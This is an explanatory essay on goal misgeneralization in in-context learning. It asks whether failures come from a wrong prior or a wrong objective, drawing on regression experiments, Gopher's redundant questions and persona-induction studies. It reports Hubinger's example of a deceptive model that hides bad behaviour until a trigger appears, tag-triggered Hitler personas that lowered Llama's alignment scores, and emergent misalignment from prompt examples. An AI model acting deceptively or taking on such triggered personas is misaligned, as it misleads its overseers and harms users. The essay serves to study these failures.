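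In the example with computer code, a sufficiently subtle flaw separates the two goals. In regression, a learner that aims at U and believes in the list answers every possible prompt the same way as one that aims at Ũ, so testing outside the training distribution cannot separate them. Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true environment from the agent's model of it, so their framework allows for a wrong belief, but their definition of goal misgeneralization refers only to policies. Their agents also choose a policy for each shift, as if they knew that the shift had occurred. If an agent knew the tasks had changed and still answered 1, a mistaken belief could not explain its answer. A regression network is not told of a shift and has only the prompt to go by.

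*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies goals that training situations rarely distinguish. In its main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese". A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a threshold C. A proxy-distinguishing shift raises the share of distinguishing situations from α in training to β in deployment.

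If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, a policy that purely pursues the proxy can count as good enough. In deployment it falls more than βC short. With returns between 0 and 1, α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. The paper's remedy is to minimize the largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. An adversary keeps choosing the situations in which the policy does worst. A policy within ε of the optimum for this objective also stays within ε of the best return in deployment. This requires that the designers can train in distinguishing situations and have a reliable reward there.

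For a network trained on a fixed list of regression tasks, new vectors are the distinguishing situations and α is zero. Training on the vectors where the network does worst should help whether the prior or the objective is wrong, because it gives the new tasks weight in the prior and also corrects a restricted objective, so an improvement would not show which was wrong.

### Whether the question is only about generalization

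One could argue that talking about inner objectives adds nothing, because whether a network contains a planner with the wrong goal is just a question about how the network generalizes. On this view, if the network's error is low on new data from the same distribution, the planner's goal makes no difference on such data.

Evan Hubinger, lead author on the 2019 paper, accepted part of this in an online exchange. He regards inner alignment as a subset of robustness, the general problem of keeping a system's behavior good when conditions change. But he replied that a system can perform perfectly on any training set and still behave catastrophically elsewhere. His example is a deceptive model that behaves perfectly, so that training will not modify it, until it encounters the factors of a certain very large number. The critic agreed that failures outside the training distribution are always possible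 and said he had meant performance within it.

For regression learners, the critic's argument is mostly right. The harm, if any, is a large error on an unfamiliar prompt, and its size is the same whatever its source. But calling the error a "generalization failure" leaves its cause open. A network with a wrong prior could still respond differently from one with a wrong objective when given more evidence, a new loss, some tuning or an internal change. The distinction is meaningful to the extent that such interventions can separate the two.

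### Longer prompts

Giving the network more examples can distinguish a wrong prior from a wrong objective only if the prior gives the true task some weight. The added evidence should then correct an error caused by the prior, but not one caused by the objective. If the prior gives the true task no weight, dMMSE converges on one of the tasks in its prior however long the prompt is, and so would a learner with a restricted objective.

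Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, worked out a case with many possible tasks. Their training vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace, like arrows confined to a sheet of paper in a room. The test vectors lie in a subspace tilted away from it by an angle θ. For a single layer of linear attention, the error with unlimited examples is

r sin²θ + σ²

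With r = 5 and no noise, that is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees. The layer recovers the part of w inside the training subspace and discards the rest. Inference from a prior confined to that subspace and least squares restricted to it would both give the same vector.

In their experiments, a six-layer transformer with 20-dimensional inputs showed the same error. But its training tasks also had a variance of 0.00001 in each direction outside the subspace, so the tilted tasks had nonzero prior weight. The examples had no noise, so twenty of them determined w completely, and correct inference would have recovered it. The network didn't, so the prior alone doesn't explain its error. This doesn't show that the network had a wrong objective, because the fifteen neglected directions together added only about 0.00015 to a mean squared output of 5, and learning them would barely have reduced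 the training loss.

When the training vectors came from two perpendicular subspaces, half from each, the same kind of network did solve tasks that lay between the two. Correct inference would succeed in both experiments, but the network succeeded only where all the relevant directions had mattered in training.

Researchers have run this test, but neither outcome separates a wrong prior from a wrong objective. If the error persists, the cause can be unrelated to either. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that a linear attention layer still does worse than the best linear predictor, even with unlimited examples at test time, unless its training prompts were also long. If the error disappears, the objective may still contain a wrong penalty, because a penalty's influence fades with more examples, just as a prior's does.

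### A different training loss

Changing the loss is more promising because it changes how answers are scored without changing the evidence. Suppose the task list is again w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example is x = 1, y = 0.1. The squared error is 0.81 for w = 1 and 1.21 for w = −1. Dividing the difference by twice the noise variance, 0.5, gives log-odds of 0.8 in favor of w = 1, so its probability is 0.69.

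Suppose the query is also x = 1, and training compares the answer with the noiseless output, which is either 1 or −1. Two learners that both assign probability 0.69 to 1 and 0.31 to −1 should still answer differently if they minimize different errors. A learner that minimizes squared error should give the mean, 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. A learner that minimizes absolute error should give the posterior median, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains, and the median here is 1. The expected absolute error is 0.62 for the answer 1 and 0.86 for 0.38, while the expected squared error is 1.24 for 1 and 0.86 for 0.38.

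The same prompt distinguishes several kinds of learner:

| Learner | Answer after squared-error training | Answer after absolute-error training |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that w is 1 or −1 and follows the training loss | 0.38 | 1 |
| Believes that w is normally distributed and follows the training loss | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Always returns the best-fitting listed task | 1 | 1 |

The normal posterior is symmetric, so its mean and median coincide and changing the loss makes no difference. A network in the last row would have a standard of its own, as the divergent-objective view requires. However, the prompt has to be ambiguous, because with y = 0.7 all the answers based on the list are 0.99 or 1.

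A second prompt could test whether the network also uses the training loss to measure how well a value of w fits the examples. Suppose the tasks come from a normal distribution, and the prompt has three examples with x = 1 and outputs 0, 0 and 1.5. If the noise is also normal, the correct estimate of w is 1.5/3.25 = 0.46, whichever loss training uses. A network that had adopted absolute error as an inner objective and minimized it over the examples would answer 0.

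In the two-task case, the best answer under absolute error is about 0.70 instead of 1 if training compares the answer with a noisy output, because the noise spreads the two possible values into overlapping distributions.

Panwar and colleagues in effect ran the squared-error half of this comparison and found that their networks matched a posterior blend of two families of tasks at every prompt length. That result is evidence that the networks don't just pick the best-fitting family. The nearest experiment with another loss is in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which trains a transformer to predict both the mean of the next output and the uncertainty around it. In theory, with a flexible enough network and unlimited data, both predictions become optimal. This supports the idea that the loss determines which summary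 of the evidence a network outputs, but it doesn't compare two losses for the same prediction, so the full comparison remains a proposal.

Each loss requires its own network, so even a clear result would show only what standard training tends to produce, not which criterion a particular finished network uses.

### Quick repair

Shah and colleagues count a model as having an ability if a little tuning brings it out. A quick fix can therefore distinguish a model that competently pursues the wrong objective from one that lacks the ability to do the task. Researchers have tried several kinds of fix.

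Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, change a single number and leave the weights alone. Attention divides its scores by a temperature τ before it turns them into weights, and a higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly. In a simplified version of softmax attention, they calculate the temperature that minimizes the error after a shift. If the inputs have variance 1 in training and a at test time, and the tasks have variance b, the best temperature for a prompt of length l in d dimensions is approximately

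τ = a + (σ² + abd) / (bl)

For long prompts this is close to a, because the layer sums products of inputs. Inputs with four times the variance therefore make its predictions about four times too large, and dividing by four corrects them. With 50 dimensions, 500 examples, b = 1 and very little noise, the formula gives 4.4.

In the regression experiments, the correction brought the layer close again to the best linear predictor after the input variance changed. With short prompts, it also removed the gap caused by extra noise. The main experiments set the weights with a formula that imitates ridge regression, so they show more about how the correction helps an ideal learner than about what training produces. Still, an error that one number can remove is poor evidence for either a missing ability or a divergent objective.

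The correction can't make up for tasks missing from training, because Kwon and colleagues' layer keeps only the part of w inside its training subspace, and rescaling that part can't move it outside the subspace. With unlimited examples, the layer's existing scale is already the best one, so the error of r sin²θ remains.

For that case, Kwon and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. They proved that an addition of rank r is enough for a layer trained on one r-dimensional subspace to solve tasks throughout a space of 2r dimensions. In five runs, gradient descent found additions close to the predicted ones. It is less clear whether the repair counts as quick. With 20 inputs and r = 5, the two thin matrices have 210 entries, nearly half as many as the 441 in the matrix they modify. The tuning also used tasks from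 the wider space, so it may have taught the layer the missing directions instead of bringing out an ability it already had. Kwon and colleagues did not measure how much training the additions saved compared with starting from scratch, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

Repairing a network without any new training avoids this difficulty. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained three-block transformers on a small set of regression vectors until the networks had learned to solve new tasks and then lost much of that ability. They computed the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter a network's output on average. Directions in weight space that matter for many prompts score higher than those that matter for only a few. They then kept only the part of the weights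 along the highest-scoring directions.

In the feedforward layer of the second block, this projection made the networks worse at their training tasks but better at new ones, closing about half the gap to their best performance earlier in training. In the attention layer of the same block, every such projection made the networks worse at both. Choosing how many directions to keep does rely on results from new tasks, but setting that one number can hardly give a network the ability to do regression. So part of the general method was still there, and the memorized material had been overriding it.

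By Shah and colleagues' standard, this is good evidence that the failure on new tasks was at least partly misdirection. It doesn't establish what was misdirected, because removing the memorized material could amount to removing either a belief in the list or an objective tied to it.

### Editing the task representation

The remaining test is to change what the network has inferred and observe how the rest of the network uses it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, ran this test on regression with six-dimensional inputs, as well as on dice and Markov chains. For each of three training tasks, they averaged the network's internal activations over many long prompts and subtracted the overall average to get a direction that represents the task. On a new prompt from one of these tasks, the activations were close to a weighted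 average of the three directions, and the weights closely followed the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

They then replaced the weights with random ones. The network's predictions moved toward those that the new weights implied, and the typical difference between the two fell from 2.8 to 1.1. An error of 1.1 is considerable when the outputs typically vary by about 2.5, so the edit captured much of the mechanism but not all of it. The result favors describing this part of the network in terms of belief, since a quantity that follows the evidence and determines the answer behaves as a posterior should. It doesn't test whether the restriction to the list is itself a belief, because every edit stayed within the three listed tasks.

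In a further experiment, three tasks made up 90% of the training prompts and many rare tasks shared the rest. Some networks trained this way also learned to solve new tasks. Yan and colleagues removed the directions for the three common tasks from the activations. In regression, this eliminated 84% of the network's usual gain from the examples on those tasks and left its performance on new tasks almost unchanged. Removing a different set of directions, found with the help of data from the rare tasks, eliminated 85% of the gain on new tasks and only 3% on the common ones. This agrees with the finding of separate circuits in Markov-chain networks.

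These networks already solved new tasks. The more telling experiment, so far only proposed, would take a network that answers new tasks as if they were old ones and remove the directions for the listed tasks while it processes a new-task prompt. If its answers moved toward ridge regression, that would mean the network had a general method but was not using it. Bernstein and colleagues' projection comes close, but it changes the weights for all prompts at once.

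An objective would be harder to edit than a belief, because an experimenter would first have to find a place where the network scores candidate answers, and Yan and colleagues' directions represent tasks, not scores. But their method could still help locate the fault in the two-task example. Weights of 0.75 on the task w = 1 and 0.25 on w = −1 imply a prediction of 0.5x, which is the right answer for the new task w = 0.5. A long prompt from that task never produces these weights, because the evidence drives the weight of w = 1 to nearly one, but an experimenter could set them by hand. If the network then predicted 0.5x, its later layers could already produce the new task's answers, and the fault would lie in the step that infers the weights.

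## Whether language models behave the same way

In the regression experiments, the memorizing and generalizing predictors could be defined because the experimenter knew how the tasks were drawn. For a language model, nobody can write down p(w), the distribution of training tasks. The training text mixes translations, tables, homework and code without labels, and nobody knows how many passages are examples of a given task or where one task ends and the next begins. The model therefore can't be compared with a memorizing predictor. It can't be compared with a generalizing predictor either, because "any task that someone might put in a prompt" does not define a distribution.

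It is hard even to tell whether a task is new to a model. The survey *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's model Opus 5 on puzzles that were meant to be unfamiliar. In one puzzle, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that its training data included that puzzle or a similar one. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by inventing tasks so arbitrary that training text is unlikely to contain them.

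### Arbitrary rules for Llama

Wang and colleagues, whose small networks fitted linear functions to quadratic prompts, also tested Llama-3-8B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. Llama stores each word in its vocabulary as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The researchers sampled 1,000 words, took the first 30 numbers of each vector and multiplied them by a random matrix with ten columns. They then assigned each word one of ten arbitrary labels, according to which of the ten results was largest. Llama's accuracy at predicting these labels stayed near 10%, the same as guessing.

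In a second version, they drew only ten words and repeated the ten word–label pairs twenty times. The model could find the earlier occurrence of the query and copy the label after it, as an induction head does, and it did far better. The older Llama-2-7B also did far better in this version.

As a control, Wang and colleagues successfully trained a small transformer on the classification task. They conclude that Llama failed because the task was outside its training distribution. But the control task was easier. Its word vectors had 20 numbers, whereas Llama would have had to learn that only 30 of 4,096 mattered and then estimate the 300 entries of W. The scoring also compared only the ten label words with one another, so we can't tell from a result of 10% whether Llama grouped the words by some familiar rule, such as their meaning, or by no rule.

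In another test, Wang and colleagues did name the familiar task in advance. The prompts asked for antonyms, capital cities, or French or German translations, with every answer spelled backward. In the antonym task, for example, the right answer for "hot" is "dloc", which is "cold" spelled backward. Llama-3-8B more often gave "toh", the query spelled backward. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the more common task, since text that reverses a word is probably more common than text that reverses its antonym.

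This resembles the regression network that settles on a listed task even though the examples contradict it. But the comparison relies on a guess about how common the two tasks are in Llama's training text. A simpler explanation is that the model had to start its answer at once, and the letters of "hot" were already in the prompt, while it would have had to work out "cold" before reversing it.

A model that first wrote "cold" and then reversed it would need only two familiar tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) studies this possibility in general. A task with zero prior probability can't be selected directly, but a plan may split it into subtasks that training did cover, though errors build up over the steps. A regression network outputs a single number and can't carry out such a plan, so zero prior probability limits it more than it limits a language model that can write out intermediate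 steps.

When several familiar rules could apply, language models seem to choose among them by how well they fit the examples. Wang and colleagues used sentences that could be classified by sentiment, subject or continent, and replaced the labels with meaningless strings. With more examples, accuracy under the criterion used in the examples rose well above accuracy under the other two.

### Nine formal tasks

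*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), a much larger study from Microsoft, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine computer science tasks. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. All but one of the tasks were yes–no questions, such as whether a string of bits contains an even number of zeros. Programs generated the data from artificial alphabets and random transition rules, so the models had to rely on the prompt. De Wynter also mislabeled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the true rule would score about 95%.

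For each task, the table gives the models' average accuracy with the best prompt. Where de Wynter also ran three conventional learners (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a small neural network), the table includes the accuracy of the best one.

| Task | Language models | Conventional learner |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a path that should visit every point of a graph once | 89% | – |
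| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check the missing piece of a maze path | 77% | – |
| Check a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check a full maze path | 63% | – |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 16% | – |

The conventional learners won on three of the five tasks, but they trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. The models' uneven performance on similar problems is more telling. Their scores on finding a pattern and checking a maze path are 31 points apart, even though a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do both.

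The models learned from the examples. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and when de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but nearly caught up with the accuracy under real instructions as examples were added. Accuracy fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples. The fall was about three times as steep when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning as when it contained only examples, although this varied greatly between tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts as learning but picks up regularities of the prompt that don't always belong to the rule. In these tests the distribution shifted between the examples and the query, whereas in the regression experiments with new tasks it shifted between training and the prompt as a whole.

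The accuracies also don't reliably show whether a model failed competently. De Wynter counted badly formatted answers as wrong, so one prompt with two examples and no instructions averaged 9% on a yes–no question, far below guessing. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) is somewhat more informative because it compares language models with a known method. On simple random languages, the models did worse than a predictor that only matches short clusters of symbols.

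These results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expected them to do better.

### A yardstick for the models of 2026

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, and built a substitute for the missing yardstick. They took a tiny programming language with five instructions and listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every added instruction. A hidden program turns strings of bits into other strings, and the prompt shows some of its inputs and outputs. The probability of an output s for a new input is then

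P(s) = weight of the programs that fit the examples and output s / weight of all programs that fit the examples

This is dMMSE's calculation with programs in place of vectors. There is no noise, so a program either fits an example or drops out.

The reference predictor always had the right answer after five examples. After eight, the models were right 62% of the time on average, and the best reached 92%. Their probabilities were much further off. Of the 46 models whose probabilities the researchers could read, 45 were further from the reference than a uniform predictor, which gives equal chances to 0, 1 and the end of the output. One version of GPT-5.6 answered 86% of the queries correctly but scored 0.33 on a scale where the uniform predictor scores 0.5 and the reference scores 1. When the models had to continue an output symbol by symbol, most of the gap came from predicting where the output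 ends, which the format of chat models may partly explain. On the bits alone, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than the uniform predictor.

Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that none of this proves poor inference. The prompt included neither the programming language nor the prior, so a model may have reasoned well from different assumptions, which is the identification problem again. They therefore looked for tests that hold under any prior.

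Without noise, a further example can only eliminate wrong programs, so the probability of the true program never falls. The preferred answer can still change from right to wrong. Suppose the true program has probability 0.2 and two wrong programs have 0.4 each, one of which agrees with the true program on the query. The right answer starts with probability 0.6. If the next example eliminates the wrong program that agreed, this falls to one third. The reference made 46 such reversals and 406 changes from wrong to right, and it had recovered from every reversal by the last example. The language models made 6,545 reversals and 13,702 changes from wrong to right, and in 24% of the cases where a model had solved a task at some point, its final answer was wrong. Another prior could produce more reversals than the reference does, but once all the remaining programs agree on the query, no reversal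 is possible under any prior. This many unrepaired reversals are hard to reconcile with consistent inference, though they don't rule it out.

In two model families, the reversals became more frequent with each stage of training after the initial training on text. In one family, they rose from 9 to 39 and then to 54 on the same 120 tasks. The small networks don't have this complication, since each had a single training objective.

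The other test uses a limit on how much a Bayesian predictor can lose. If the predictor gives the true program prior weight q, its total logarithmic loss on an output is at most log₂(1/q) bits. The models lost more than 10 bits in 87% of the sequences, so a prior that explains these losses must give the true program a weight below 1 in 1,024. This rules out little, because even the indifferent predictor, which loses 1.58 bits per symbol, loses more than 10 bits on half of the test outputs.

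The wrong answers provide further evidence about the three views. Among the models with complete records, 41% of errors were exact copies of an output in the examples, and the share was 70% after eight examples. Only 2.8% of errors matched the answer with the highest probability under the reference. These models more often reused answers from the prompt, unlike the regression networks, which often fell back on tasks from training.

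### "What's 6?"

The result closest to a divergent goal comes from a 2022 experiment by Shah and colleagues. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as q + f. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for one value, then the other, before giving the result. The researchers then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

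Gopher usually asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknown variables, but it also asked a question when there were none. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and, after the user answered 6, gave the correct result, 8. According to the instructions at the top of the prompt, expressions might involve "zero or more unknown variables" and the computer asks for the values of unknown ones. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

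By their definition this is goal misgeneralization, because the model can do the arithmetic (with occasional errors) and its behavior fits another task that one can state. The definition doesn't settle whether anything inside Gopher should be called a goal, and a pattern copied from the dialogues explains most of what it did.

In all ten dialogues the computer's first reply is a question. A predictor that ignored the expression and only counted first replies, adding one to each count as in the urn experiment, would assign a probability of 11/12 to another question. Gopher did more than count, since it asked one or three questions where every example had two. It gave the answer after the user supplied the 6, although every example had a second question at that point. It had apparently learned to check for missing values, but not to do so before the first reply, where the examples never required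 it.

So the examples fit two rules, and the model followed the wrong one. Adding a single dialogue without unknowns to the examples would test this. If the redundant questions then stopped, the ambiguity of the examples would be enough to explain them. If the model instead had a goal of questioning the user, the questions should be more likely to persist, and should also appear in prompts where they take another form or where asking them has a disadvantage.

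dMMSE's errors come from the training list, but Gopher got its wrong rule from the prompt, which also contained the instruction that contradicted the rule. If Gopher did misgeneralize a goal, that goal lasted only as long as the conversation.

### Personas inferred from examples

Examples in a prompt can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* explains this as inference about the source of a text. A model trained to continue text has to infer who is speaking, and its own earlier answers in a conversation are evidence about the speaker.

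Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn the idea into a formula. A persona competes with everything that is not that persona, and the log-odds in its favor after N examples are

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting value, and γ and α work as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, except that N now counts examples instead of training. Suppose b is −6, so that the persona starts with odds of about 1 to 400, and every example adds 1. Its probability is 12% after four examples, 50% after six and 88% after eight. Steady evidence thus produces a sudden change in behavior.

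Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. The prompts contained up to 128 yes–no answers that fitted the persona. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, and assumed that steering shifts b. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The formula also predicted how far steering would move the S-shaped curve, which is stronger evidence than the shape alone, because many processes produce an S-shaped curve. However, the formula doesn't predict b from the training text, so the researchers have to estimate b from the model's answers.

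*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, an early 2026 LessWrong post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, applied the formula to a more striking case. They filled the prompt with individually harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born or what music he liked. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after six such facts and nearly always after ten to fifteen. Its answers to unrelated questions also changed, for instance on gender roles or what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated how well aligned these answers were, and the average fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the drop was smaller, from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score stayed above 70.

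The shift can depend on a trigger. The researchers put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed them with untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model answered as Hitler when the next question had tags and more like the assistant when it didn't. Tagging the assistant's answers instead of the Hitler facts reversed the pattern.

By contrast, facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a persona needs substantial prior weight from the training text, which the text gives to a famous person but not to a list of birds. That is plausible, but they inferred the low prior from the failure it is meant to explain.

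Fine-tuning also seems to shift the balance between the model's prior and the examples in its prompt. After two passes of fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it restored only 14%, as one would expect if training had shifted the prior too far for a few examples to outweigh.

The effect extends beyond famous people. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow sets of examples led Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect. Afonin and colleagues attribute the misaligned answers to a conflict between following the context and the model's safety objectives. Telling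 the models to put safety first reduced the effect, and telling them to put the context first increased it. This resembles the competition between mechanisms, though the instructions could equally well work by shifting the model's belief about what the user wants.

A persona meets several of the tests for a divergent objective, since its answers are competent, systematic and far from what the developers intended. But a model can play a character without adopting its aims. In a reply to a comment, Berczi calls the effect of examples "largely role-play", because the models infer that the user wants a persona and try to identify it. The group's early experiments suggest that fine-tuned personas are less like role-play.

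*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows how one might check. The study examined the representation that separates statements fine-tuned models treat as true from those they treat as false. Training a model to play a character greatly changed what it said but changed this representation surprisingly little. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general, shifted the representation even for statements far from the subject of the training. The same measurement could show whether putting ten facts about Hitler in Llama's prompt changes the model's beliefs along with its answers, but detecting a change in its goals would require a separate test.
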